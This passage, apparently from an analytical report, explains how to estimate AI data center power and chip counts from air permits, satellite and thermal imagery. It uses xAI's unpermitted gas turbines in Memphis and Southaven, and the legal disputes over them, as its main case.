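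Knowing who owns a building isn't always enough to tell which chips are in it. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but Epoch AI estimates that each also accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. A company-wide average mix could therefore be wrong for a particular building. The mix also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing capacity of those shipments doubled, so the average chip became about 20 percent more powerful in three months.

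The method is partly circular for xAI. Epoch AI estimates the company's chip holdings from its data centers, so that estimate isn't independent evidence of what a data center contains.

In late 2026, it is especially hard to guess which chip a building has. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300, a later Blackwell chip, had become the majority of the AI computing capacity Nvidia sold. But Nvidia reported that Rubin racks were already running at Microsoft, Oracle, Google Cloud and two smaller cloud companies. A B300 has about the same 8-bit performance as a B200 and needs slightly more power, so 300 MW of them would provide roughly 240,000 H100e. If the building has Rubin instead, that estimate is less than half the true figure.

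### Which errors matter most

The GB200 estimate of 103,000 chips depends on four inputs. The ranges below are rough judgments, each meant to have about an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. An error factor of 2 means the range runs from half the central value to double it.

| Input | Central value | Range | Error factor | Share of combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power inferred from the permit | 300 MW | 150 to 600 MW | 2 | 93% |
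| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.64 | 1.17 | 5% |
| Server power per chip | 1.83 kW | 1.66 to 2.01 kW | 1.10 | 2% |
| Allowance for other IT equipment | 1.14 | 1.09 to 1.20 | 1.05 | Under 1% |

If all four errors pushed the estimate the same way, it would be off by a factor of 2.7. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will usually cancel. The standard way to combine independent error factors is to add the squares of their logarithms:

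combined factor = exp √[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.17)² + (ln 1.10)² + (ln 1.05)²] = 2.05

The range is therefore about 50,000 to 211,000 chips. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from facility power. Knowing the peak PUE exactly would only reduce the combined uncertainty factor from 2.05 to 2.02, so time is better spent looking for the substation or the cooling equipment than refining the PUE.

An estimate of facility power can be off by more than a factor of 2 when the permit is the only evidence that the generators cover the full load. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the central estimate from the diesel generators was too low by a factor of about 2.3, and at Port Washington the generators' capacity was too low by a factor of 14.

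Not knowing the chip generation adds a second large error to the total in H100e. If the campus could have anything from H100s to Rubins, its computing capacity might be roughly half or double the GB200 figure. Another factor of 2 for this raises the combined factor to 2.7, for a range of about 96,000 to 700,000 H100e. Dating the building and identifying the chip owner can remove most of this error. For the newest sites, server power per chip also becomes a serious source of error, since the owner may or may not use power sharing.

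Epoch AI's estimates are more precise because it has more evidence. Its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in about 80 percent of cases. Replacing the first two rows of the table with this factor gives a combined factor of 1.42 and a range of about 72,000 to 146,000 GB200 chips.

An estimate from a permit alone shouldn't use the 1.4, because Epoch AI can also estimate IT power directly from the size and number of cooling units in satellite images. Its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values based on other evidence, such as known chip counts. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those reference values, so its errors at new sites may be larger.

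Estimates from satellite images can also be far off. Epoch AI's cooling model once gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because it treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. That figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Someone with only a permit couldn't check an estimate against the building or its cooling equipment.

### What a chip count leaves open

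The calculation gives the number of chips the site could power, which may be more than the number installed. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the first building was fully operational only in late September. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates a May opening. The formula also assumes that all the IT power goes to AI. A cloud company can fill some of the halls with ordinary servers, and its diesel generators would look the same.

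The company that uses a site's chips often rents them from another company. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Several companies can also share a site, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2. Crediting all of a site's chips to the company on the permit could therefore lead to large errors in estimates of how much computing capacity each AI company has.

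An air permit for generators doesn't show whether the chips train models or serve them, because the same GPUs can do either and an owner can switch them without changing the generators. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so even a campus with a single owner may use much of its capacity for work unrelated to the owner's most advanced models.

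An air permit doesn't show whether a site's chips work as one cluster, because it doesn't cover network cables. Training a single model across 100,000 chips requires very fast connections between them. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a site can run many jobs at once. The operator of a campus with 260,000 H100e might use all of them for one training run or divide them among hundreds of customers.

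## Why turbines may be running with no permit on file

By November 2025, 18 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, were powering xAI's Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). None of them had an air permit, so a search for one would have found nothing. xAI's consultants had put the turbines' combined output at 400.5 MW in emails to the state, which the NAACP attached to its *Complaint* (2026) against the company. If the off-grid ratios from Meta's and OpenAI's plants apply here, the turbines could reliably supply 260 to 304 MW, enough for roughly 90,000 to 104,000 GB200 chips at a peak PUE of 1.4.

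The site had a permit file, but it didn't cover the turbines running there. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech applied in August 2025 to build a different fleet at the same address, and got the permit in March 2026. The planned fleet would emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year, while the 27 turbines on site by the end of 2025 could emit about 1,733 tons. Because the application described a plant that xAI hadn't built, someone who found it in autumn 2025 might have concluded that nothing was running yet.

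Some permits exist but are hard to find, such as the Texas permits by rule. At Southaven, xAI had no permit because the state had told the company it didn't need one. Elsewhere, owners have installed equipment before the agency decided whether to issue a permit.

### The case for an exemption

The Clean Air Act requires construction permits for stationary sources, but it excludes transport engines and "nonroad engines", such as those in construction equipment, from that category. Under EPA's rules, a portable engine can also count as nonroad if it stays at one site for less than a year. A contractor can therefore tow a diesel generator to a building site for a few months without the construction permit a power plant would need.

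In August 2024, a source close to xAI applied the same idea to the company's turbines in Memphis, telling a local newspaper that the site could operate them "by right for 364 days", according to the letter Memphis Community Against Pollution and its allies sent to the county. The Shelby County Health Department also treated the turbines as temporary machines that needed no permit.

There is a reasonable practical case for running turbines without a permit. They arrive on trailers and can be hauled away again. A PSD permit can take one to three years, so a turbine that will be gone within 12 months might leave before its permit is issued. Local regulators also agreed with xAI, first in Memphis and then in Mississippi, and a company can usually expect an air agency to know its own rules.

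### The 10 MMBtu/h argument

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers signed the Memphis letter, argues that turbines of this size can't be nonroad engines however long they stay. The argument depends on how three definitions fit together:

1. Under the Clean Air Act, an engine is not a nonroad engine if it is subject to standards under Section 111, which lets EPA set emission limits for new industrial equipment.
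2. EPA's Section 111 standards for turbines, known as Subpart KKKK, apply to stationary combustion turbines with a heat input of at least 10 MMBtu/h.
3. In those standards, a turbine is "stationary" if it doesn't propel itself, and isn't meant to be propelled, while doing its job. It may still "be mounted on a vehicle for portability".

A turbine that generates electricity on a parked trailer fits the third definition. If its heat input is above the threshold, it is subject to Section 111 and so can't be a nonroad engine. It is then a stationary source, which needs a permit regardless of the 364-day limit, unless state or local rules contain some other exemption.

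The threshold of 10 MMBtu/h is so low that almost any turbine useful to an AI campus would be too big for the exemption. At the heat rate of the Solar SMT-130, one of xAI's mobile turbines in Memphis, it corresponds to only about 1 MW of electricity, and the SMT-130's own heat input is 15 times the threshold. Small turbines are less efficient, so they reach the threshold at a lower output. Solar's 1.2 MW model burns 17 MMBtu/h, which would put the cutoff near 0.7 MW. SELC was less certain about 14 smaller turbines at the site because nobody had confirmed their model, but it estimated about 25 MMBtu/h each if they were the 2.5 MW units that press reports described.

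SELC seems to have the better reading, because EPA wrote the definition of "stationary" to include turbines mounted on vehicles. That wording would have very little effect if putting a turbine on a trailer took it out of the standards. The definitions are a little circular, though, and a defender of the exemption could argue that Subpart KKKK never applied to portable turbines, because Section 111 covers stationary sources and a nonroad engine is not a stationary source.

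SELC's argument about turbines doesn't apply to trailer-mounted diesel or gas piston engines, because EPA's standards for piston engines exclude nonroad engines by definition. Even if SELC is right, a campus could still run a row of these engines for less than a year without a construction permit.

### Mississippi's letter of July 29, 2025

xAI asked for an exemption in Southaven before the turbines arrived. Its vice president of operations emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) on July 25, 2025, and the head of the department's air division replied four days later. Whitlock (2025), in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, agreed that the turbines needed no permit as long as two conditions held. Each had to be "mobile", meaning that it stayed on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", meaning that xAI intended it to be on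 site for less than 12 months.

Whitlock "implores" xAI to keep NOx and fine particles down, given the area's existing air quality, and asks what extra controls it will use. But he set no limit on emissions or on the number of turbines. The 12 months also applied to each turbine separately, so a plant could in principle run for longer by replacing its turbines. xAI began with 18 turbines and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

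Whitlock relied on Rule 2.13.D of Mississippi's air rules, which lists types of equipment that need no construction permit. The NAACP counts fifteen exclusions, including recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food. One covers mobile sources, but none covers equipment merely because it is temporary. The NAACP argues that "mobile source" in the Clean Air Act means something that operates while in motion, like a car, a train or a bulldozer.

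The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) said the federal requirements for mobile turbines don't apply to temporary sources, according to DeSoto County News. The Southern Environmental Law Center told Our Tupelo that MDEQ was misreading an exemption meant for much smaller generators (*State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

The site itself didn't look very temporary. The NAACP lists concrete pads under the turbines, at least ten transformers, gas and water lines, and exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building. Concrete costs more than gravel or timber mats and lasts longer, which the NAACP takes as a sign that xAI means to use the site for years. This is fair evidence that the site will stay in use but weaker evidence that any one turbine will stay there, because xAI planned a permanent plant on the site and could use the same pads and power lines for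 it.

MDEQ also couldn't settle the matter alone, because a federal judge can interpret Mississippi's air rules differently. The rules are enforceable in federal court because EPA has approved them as the state's implementation plan, its official program for meeting federal air standards.

Whitlock's letter is nearly useless for estimating the size of the campus because it contains no turbine models, ratings or count. Those details were in the emails that xAI's consultants sent MDEQ over the next five months. A public records request for "permits and applications" could miss both the letter and the emails, so it should also ask for exemption requests, applicability determinations and correspondence with the company's consultants. Permits for other kinds of pollution can help too. Correspondence about a stormwater permit for the Southaven address names the same xAI vice president as a responsible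 officer of MZX Tech, which connects the little-known subsidiary to xAI.

### EPA's January 2026 turbine rule

EPA issued new standards for turbines in January 2026, when 27 turbines were at Southaven. The standards include a category for temporary turbines, which can stay at one site for up to 24 months. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* presented the rule as the end of the exemption. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP together with SELC, similarly says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that EPA ruled such turbines need permits before they can run.

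The rule affects permits only indirectly. It sets emission limits, while the duty to get a construction permit comes from New Source Review and the state plans. But EPA wrote the category for temporary turbines under Section 111, and the Clean Air Act excludes any engine subject to Section 111 standards from the definition of a nonroad engine. EPA now sets stationary-source limits for turbines that stay up to two years, so it is hard to argue that a turbine becomes a nonroad engine just because it will leave within one. A small temporary turbine might still qualify for a quick minor-source permit or for an exemption under a state's rules.

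Nearly two weeks after the rule, a thermal camera on a Floodlight drone showed unpermitted turbines still running in Southaven. MDEQ later set dates for xAI to retire the temporary turbines and let some of them stay past the original deadline.

EPA's own position is also unclear. According to Clark Hill, the agency has suggested elsewhere that temporary turbines might count as mobile engines. It has brought no enforcement case against xAI, and in July 2026 its administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*).

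### The NAACP lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue a polluter when regulators don't. For most violations they must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already pursuing its own case in court. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent their notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and MZX Tech 60 days later, on April 14.

They argue that Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new stationary source, large or small, unless a listed exemption applies. They say the plant also needed a PSD permit because the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. They think the MZX Tech permit of March 2026 doesn't help xAI because it covers different turbines and Mississippi's rules don't let a later permit excuse earlier construction.

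The plaintiffs want xAI to stop running the turbines until it has permits and pollution controls, and to pay up to $124,426 per day for each violation. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continues.

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the suit. Its lawyers argued that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that suits of this kind are unconstitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

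The Justice Department also asked to join the case and end it. It argued that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job, which includes deciding not to enforce it. It added that the turbines support xAI's Grok system, which the military uses (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

Judge Debra Brown rejected the request on October 19. She held that the government could join the suit but not end it. She wrote that Congress had given the government one way to block a citizen suit, which is to bring and diligently pursue its own case. She found the national security argument irrelevant to the motion. The federal appeals court had already refused to pause the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

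In the ruling that matters most for permits, Brown denied xAI's own motion on October 30, writing that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan. xAI had argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its view but said that view didn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

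This leaves xAI without the exemption MDEQ gave it, at least in Brown's court, but she hasn't decided whether the company broke the law. She also hasn't ruled on penalties, where the MDEQ letter might still count in xAI's favor.

On October 23, a week before that ruling, the Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case can't continue over the government's objection. She had already rejected much the same argument, so the claim may mainly be a way to get it before the appeals court. Earthjustice's case page lists no injunction and no ruling after October 30, so as of early December 2026 no court had ordered the turbines to stop.

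Other courts don't have to follow Brown, and her holding concerns Mississippi's plan, so it doesn't decide, for example, what Shelby County's rules required in Memphis. In December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss as moot an appeal by the NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki about the dispute. A dismissal for mootness would leave open whether temporary turbines needed permits there.

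The case could still change what owners file. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily prevent a private suit. If higher courts agree with Brown, a two-paragraph letter would be poor protection for a plant worth hundreds of millions of dollars. More owners would have a reason to apply before their turbines arrive, and fewer turbines would be missing from the files. If xAI wins on appeal, other companies may ask their own states for similar letters.

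### Equipment installed before its permit

An owner can also agree that a permit is needed but start installing equipment before getting it. In Covington, Georgia, aerial photographs of work at a site led to a stop-work order. The plans there included a 90 MW gas plant and 36 diesel generators.

Cases like this don't depend on what counts as a nonroad engine, because a 90 MW gas plant is a stationary source under any interpretation. If the database shows an application still under review, the machines in it may or may not exist yet, so a recent photograph is better evidence than the application's status. The machines at Covington existed while their application was under review, whereas Goodnight's turbines did not yet exist in February 2026.

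If the 36 diesels at Covington are as large as the average generator in Northern Virginia, about 2.6 MW, they total 94 MW. That is so close to the 90 MW of gas that the diesels may well be there to back up the gas plant. Adding the two would give 184 MW, perhaps twice the load the site could support.

A stop-work order can be useful because it draws on an inspector's description of what is at the site, while a permit application describes what the owner wants to build. Agencies may keep enforcement records apart from permit files, so a records request should also cover inspection reports, complaints and notices of violation.

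### EPA's 2026 proposal

Owners may soon be able to legally build more of each campus before getting a permit. EPA used to read the ban on building before a permit broadly, so it could cover a foundation or a building meant to hold the polluting equipment. In September 2025 the agency announced a narrower reading that lets an owner build the parts of a site that don't emit pollution while the permit application is pending. EPA's 2026 proposal on preconstruction permitting would write that approach into the regulations.

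Most of a data center emits nothing on site, so the server halls, substation and cooling equipment could all be built before the agency approves any generators. The owner would still need a permit before installing turbines or diesels, so the equipment list should become public before the machines run. But the list could come out much later in the project, so permits could no longer give much, if any, earlier notice than satellite images. Neighbors would also be commenting on the generators after the owner had spent much of the money, when a refusal would be far more costly.

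The change would be larger for minor sources, such as most fleets of backup generators, if EPA also drops the federal notice requirement for their permits. In states that then dropped their own requirement, the first public sign of a diesel fleet might be the finished permit, which people would have to look for themselves. Other states could keep their notice rules, so the public might learn of a campus there a year before it opens but not notice an identical one in a neighboring state until someone photographed the generators.

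## Counting turbines from the air: xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI announced its first large data center, Colossus 1, on June 5, 2024. A week later at least 16 gas turbines stood beside the building, a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis. The company didn't apply for an air permit until January 2025, and the county didn't issue one until July. In the meantime, anyone who wanted to know how much power the site could generate had to count machines in photographs. The local utility, the county and the companies involved have since released enough figures to show how good those counts were.

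### The first count and its mistake

When the county answered the lawyers' records request on August 1, 2024, it had no permit applications for the address and no notes of meetings about xAI. Nine days later, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) confirmed that the turbines had no air permit. The story's photograph was more useful than the records request because it showed the make and model of the largest machines.

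The letter that Memphis Community Against Pollution and its allies sent to the county on August 26 combined this photograph with satellite images from the company Planet. The satellite images showed 18 turbines, plus three that didn't seem to be operating yet. Four of the 18 were Solar SMT-130s, which the maker's data sheet rates at 16 MW each. Nobody could identify the other 14. The letter used 2.5 MW for each of them, a figure from a news article that got it from an X user with no connection to xAI.

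4 × 16 MW + 14 × 2.5 MW = 99 MW

The lawyers rounded this to 100 MW and warned that nobody had verified the smaller model. The 14 machines were later identified as 5.2 MW units. With those, and the 16.5 MW that later documents use for the SMT-130, the same 18 turbines come to:

4 × 16.5 MW + 14 × 5.2 MW = 138.8 MW

The turbine count was correct, but the estimated total capacity was 40 MW, or 29 percent, too low. The 14 small turbines accounted for almost all of the shortfall.

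In 2024, the head of Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, told the city council that xAI could use up to 150 MW at peak times. He also said that a nearby substation would be able to supply 50 MW by August 1, WREG reported. Subtracting one from the other leaves 100 MW for the turbines, exactly the total from the mistaken ratings, so this obvious check would have made the wrong figure look better.

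The size of the turbines was a better clue. The letter mentions how large the 14 were compared with the SMT-130s, but only as evidence that they burned enough fuel to need a permit. Measuring them in the satellite images and comparing them with manufacturers' drawings might have ruled out a capacity of 2.5 MW.

Assuming the wrong turbine model distorted the pollution estimate even more than the capacity estimate. For the 14 small turbines, the lawyers used a supplier's guarantee of 0.155 pounds of NOx per MWh, which gives a total of 24 tons a year. Without SCR, 73 MW of turbines at the federal limit of 25 ppm would emit roughly 320 tons a year. The August letter estimated about 130 tons for the whole site and ranked it ninth among the county's NOx sources. Congressman Frank Pallone's letter to Elon Musk (Pallone, 2026) describes the slightly smaller fleet of June 2024 as able to emit hundreds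 of tons, which would make it the county's third-largest source.

### From 16 turbines to 35

SELC, whose lawyers had signed the August letter, kept counting. Its satellite dates, with the August count at the corrected ratings, show how the fleet grew:

| Date | Turbines | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Average per turbine (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2024 | 16 | 105.8 | 6.6 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 138.8 | 7.7 |
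| March 13, 2025 | 35 | 421.4 | 12.0 |

Between August and March, the number of turbines almost doubled, but their total capacity tripled. Someone who counted 35 turbines in March and assumed the same mix of sizes as in August would have estimated 270 MW, which is 36 percent too low.

The totals also reveal something about the models. Fourteen 5.2 MW machines and two SMT-130s add up to exactly 105.8 MW, so xAI probably had all of the small units in place by June 12 and then added two more SMT-130s over the summer. If those 18 machines were all still there in March, the fleet of 35 breaks down like this:

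| Turbines | Number | Rating each (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small units from June 2024 | 14 | 5.2 | 72.8 |
| SMT-130s from summer 2024 | 4 | 16.5 | 66.0 |
| Turbines added by March 2025 | 17 | 16.6 on average | 282.6 |
| **All** | **35** | **12.0 on average** | **421.4** |

The average rating of the 17 additions is so close to an SMT-130's that most of them could be SMT-130s, but they can't all be. Twenty-one SMT-130s and 14 small units would total 419.3 MW, not 421.4 MW, and no other combination of 35 turbines from those two models totals 421.4 MW either, so at least one turbine must have had a different rating. The additions could also be a wider mix, with some turbines much larger than an SMT-130 and others much smaller.

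These dates are easy to get wrong when copied between documents. According to Pallone's letter, xAI added turbines "between June 2025 and March 2026". Those dates appear to be a year late, because the fleet had already reached 35 in March 2025. A reader who relied on them would combine the largest turbine fleet with the larger grid connection of 2026 and get about 720 MW, although the site never had both at once.

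### Identifying a turbine from a photograph

Satellite images taken from almost directly overhead show mostly the tops of trailers. An analyst can count large machines in these images if they can tell turbines from the control rooms, transformers and air filters parked beside them, but often can't distinguish two models of similar length.

On March 31, 2025, SELC got a better view from a plane flown by SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots. From low altitude, a photographer can shoot the same machine from several sides and capture the details that distinguish one model from another. These include the position and shape of the exhaust stack, the size of the air intake, the number of trailers per unit, and sometimes the maker's name.

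The analyst can then work through the fleet in groups:

1. Sort the machines that look alike, and count each group.
2. Estimate their length from something of known size in the same picture, such as a shipping container or a road trailer.
3. Compare the group with the makers' photographs and drawings. For a mobile turbine the stationary version can help too, since the SMT-130 is a Titan 130 on a trailer.
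4. Take the rating from the data sheet for that exact model, and multiply it by the count.

Once the models are known, the analyst can go back to older satellite images and give the same machines the right ratings.

Assigning a rating to a turbine model still takes care, because a maker can sell several versions in nearly identical housings. Rating an SMT-130 at 16 rather than 16.5 MW matters little, but mistaking a small unit for an SMT-130 would overstate its capacity by more than a factor of three. In a fleet like this one, it's worth spending more time on the largest group of similar machines than on a single doubtful trailer. Missing one average turbine changes the total by 3 percent, whereas using 2.5 MW for each of the 14 small units would lower it by 9 percent.

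The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) published the photographs on April 9. Its *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) gives the fleet's capacity as 422 MW, almost the same as a 425 MW gas plant that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, runs in nearby Brownsville. SELC described all 35 turbines as in use, but an ordinary photograph is weak evidence for that, because a turbine burning natural gas usually produces no visible smoke and can look the same whether or not it is running.

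### What the thermal camera showed

Memphis Mayor Paul Young soon disputed that xAI was using the whole fleet, saying the company had told him it was running only 15 of the turbines. On April 23, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and SouthWings flew over again with a thermal camera. The images showed at least 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025).

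A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, which increases with temperature. Gas turbine exhaust is typically around 500°C, so the stack of a running turbine stands out from its surroundings. Sunlight warms metal by only tens of degrees. A turbine that has just shut down stays hot for a while, which could explain one or two bright stacks in a picture, but not plausibly 18. Unless xAI had switched off more than half of its running turbines just before the plane arrived, the mayor's figure was wrong for that day.

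Young may have been repeating the number in xAI's permit application, which was also 15. If so, he or the company had confused the turbines xAI wanted to keep with those it was using.

The image doesn't show how much electricity the turbines were generating. A turbine at half load moves less gas through its stack, but the gas can be about as hot as at full load. The brightness also depends on the viewing angle, the surface of the metal and the color scale set by the camera or analyst.

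Hot stacks are consistent with a wide range of turbine output. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 200,000 Nvidia chips and 278 MW of IT power from February 2025, or 389 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Suppose 33 average turbines, with a combined capacity of 397 MW, were running on April 23. If xAI's new 150 MW grid connection was already working, the turbines needed to supply only 239 MW even at peak load, or 60 percent of their capacity. If the site was still getting just 8 MW from an older substation, they needed to supply 381 MW, or 96 percent.

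The same calculation couldn't have refuted the mayor's claim, because fifteen SMT-130s and a 150 MW grid connection supply about 397 MW, enough for all of the chips. Refuting it required a picture of the stacks.

One flight can't show how many hours a year the turbines run either. The 33 turbines might have been running day and night or might have started that morning, and the two cold ones might have started that afternoon. Several flights on unannounced dates would give a better idea of how often each machine runs.

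### The application for 15 turbines

Hardiman reports in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution* that the public learned about xAI's permit application in January 2025, after The Daily Memphian obtained a copy. The applicant, CTC Property LLC, wanted to run 15 SMT-130 turbines, with a total capacity of 247 MW, around the clock for at least five years.

The application gave the model and rating of every turbine that xAI meant to keep, but an analyst who relied on it that spring would have missed 20 temporary turbines and 174 MW of capacity. The draft permit didn't mention the temporary turbines. According to the Memphis Flyer, the health department said they weren't pertinent to an application for permanent ones.

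The number 15 may have come from a pollution limit. CTC Property estimated that the turbines would emit 9.79 tons of formaldehyde a year, and a site becomes a major source of hazardous air pollutants at 10 tons of any one of them. Each turbine therefore accounts for about 0.65 tons:

15 turbines: 9.79 tons

16 turbines: 9.79 × 16 ÷ 15 = 10.44 tons

Fifteen is the largest number of turbines that fits under the emissions limit for this kind of permit. To run 20, an applicant would have needed lower emissions per turbine, fewer running hours or a different kind of permit.

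Demand could explain the number of turbines just as well. When the application became public, xAI couldn't count on more than 150 MW from the grid. Fortune (2025) reported that MLGW was still working on that connection and that its chief executive said it was uncertain "when or if" a second 150 MW would come online. Adding fifteen SMT-130s to the first 150 MW would bring the total to 397 MW, just above the 389 MW that 200,000 chips would need. But this match depends on the assumed peak PUE of 1.4. At 1.2, the chips would need 334 MW, and 12 turbines would be enough.

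The formaldehyde explanation seems a little stronger because it doesn't depend on a guess about cooling. Either way, the application is poor evidence of the most power xAI wanted on site. When an applicant's emissions fall just below a threshold, its equipment list is better treated as a minimum.

### The permit, the appeal and the cut to 12

On May 1, 2025, xAI reached full operation of what it called Phase I, with a new substation bringing its grid supply to 150 MW. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association that had become xAI's main public spokesman in Memphis, announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that the company would start removing turbines. About half of those operating would stay to power the Phase II chips until another substation opened in the fall, and would then become backup.

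On June 17, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* says xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines. The chamber had already announced the removals, and half of 33 is close to the 15 turbines in the application, so the final number doesn't show how much the threat of a lawsuit mattered.

The health department approved the permit for 15 turbines on July 2. Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that the removals weren't finished and imaging still showed 24 turbines on site. The permit therefore covered nine fewer turbines than were on site the day it was issued. It runs until January 2, 2027, and gave xAI until September 1 to install pollution controls.

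Those controls include SCR, with a NOx limit of 2 ppm. Fifteen SMT-130s running all year at that level would emit about 87 tons, compared with more than 1,000 tons at 25 ppm. SCR therefore keeps the plant well below the 250-ton threshold for a PSD permit.

xAI promised that its plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to WREG. The Greater Memphis Chamber accused opponents of spreading misinformation and called the 15 turbines a secondary backup, to be used only after the site's batteries. SELC's Amanda Garcia told the Tri-State Defender that the decision "flies in the face" of the hundreds of residents who had opposed it.

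The chamber's description of the turbines as "backup" didn't fit the site that summer and was at best a plan for later. xAI had 200,000 chips and 150 MW from the grid, so without the turbines it could have been more than 200 MW short at peak load. The chamber itself had said in May that the turbines were powering the Phase II chips. Earthjustice also describes the site as running on both permitted turbines and TVA power by the end of the summer.

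Officials were also reluctant to say who was responsible for the temporary turbines. The chamber and the mayor cited a 364-day exemption, while the county's health director said her agency had no jurisdiction over the turbines, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Citizen Suit Action/Clean Air Act* (2025). On July 16, SELC appealed both the permit and the department's policy on temporary turbines. The county's air pollution board heard seven hours of arguments before dismissing the appeals that December, and several members expressed serious concerns about the department's decisions, SELC reports.

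In a notice dated April 7, 2026, the Shelby County Health Department said it intended to approve CTC Property's request to reduce its permitted fleet from 15 SMT-130s to 12. A satellite image taken on May 13 showed 12 SMT-130s, or 198 MW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

xAI most likely made this cut because it needed fewer turbines once it had more grid power. It may also have wanted the three machines elsewhere. The formaldehyde limit can't explain the cut, because emissions from 15 turbines were already below it.

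### Grid power and batteries

The site always had grid power as well as turbines, so comparing turbine capacity with the chips' power demand requires a date for each grid connection. Before the new substation opened, xAI's grid power came from an existing substation nearby. MLGW had planned to raise that substation's capacity to 50 MW in August 2024, but its *2025 xAI Update* (2025) lists only 8 MW from the adjacent substation, along with 142 MW from the new one. The early grid supply was therefore between 8 and 50 MW. Epoch AI's satellite notes describe the new substation as almost connected on March 6, 2025, and the chamber confirmed the full 150 MW by May.

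MLGW expected to supply another 150 MW by December 2025 if TVA approved it. Epoch AI found that the last substation appeared complete and connected in February 2026, and Cleanview also credits the site with 300 MW of grid power. Part of that can be unavailable when regional demand is high, because xAI has agreed to reduce its grid use at those times.

The batteries help with those interruptions but, like the ones at Meta's Ohio plant, don't add to the supply. Their published ratings also conflict. The chamber reported 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks in May 2025. Cleanview's timeline for the same month lists 168 Megapacks totaling 324 MW, or 1.9 MW each, but elsewhere on the page it rates 119 of them at about 120 MW, or 1 MW each. Tesla sells versions that discharge at different speeds, which may explain the difference.

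### The power supply beside the chips

The table compares the site's nameplate supply with its power needs. The last column is Epoch AI's IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Date | Turbines (MW) | Grid (MW) | Total supply (MW) | Chips (H100e) | Facility power needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 139 | 8 to 50 | 147 to 189 | 25,000 | 49 |
| September 2, 2024 | 139 | 8 to 50 | 147 to 189 | 100,000 | 195 |
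| Mid-March 2025 | 421 | 8 to 50 | 429 to 471 | 200,000 | 389 |
| September 17, 2025 | 247 | 150 | 397 | 209,000 | 375 |
| May 2026 | 198 | 300 | 498 | 276,000 | 476 |

In early August 2024, xAI had about three times as much power as its chips needed. Three weeks later, it had slightly too little, because the number of chips had quadrupled while the turbines had hardly changed. Turbines can arrive weeks before the servers they are meant for, so during construction their capacity is a better guide to the next phase than to the chips already running.

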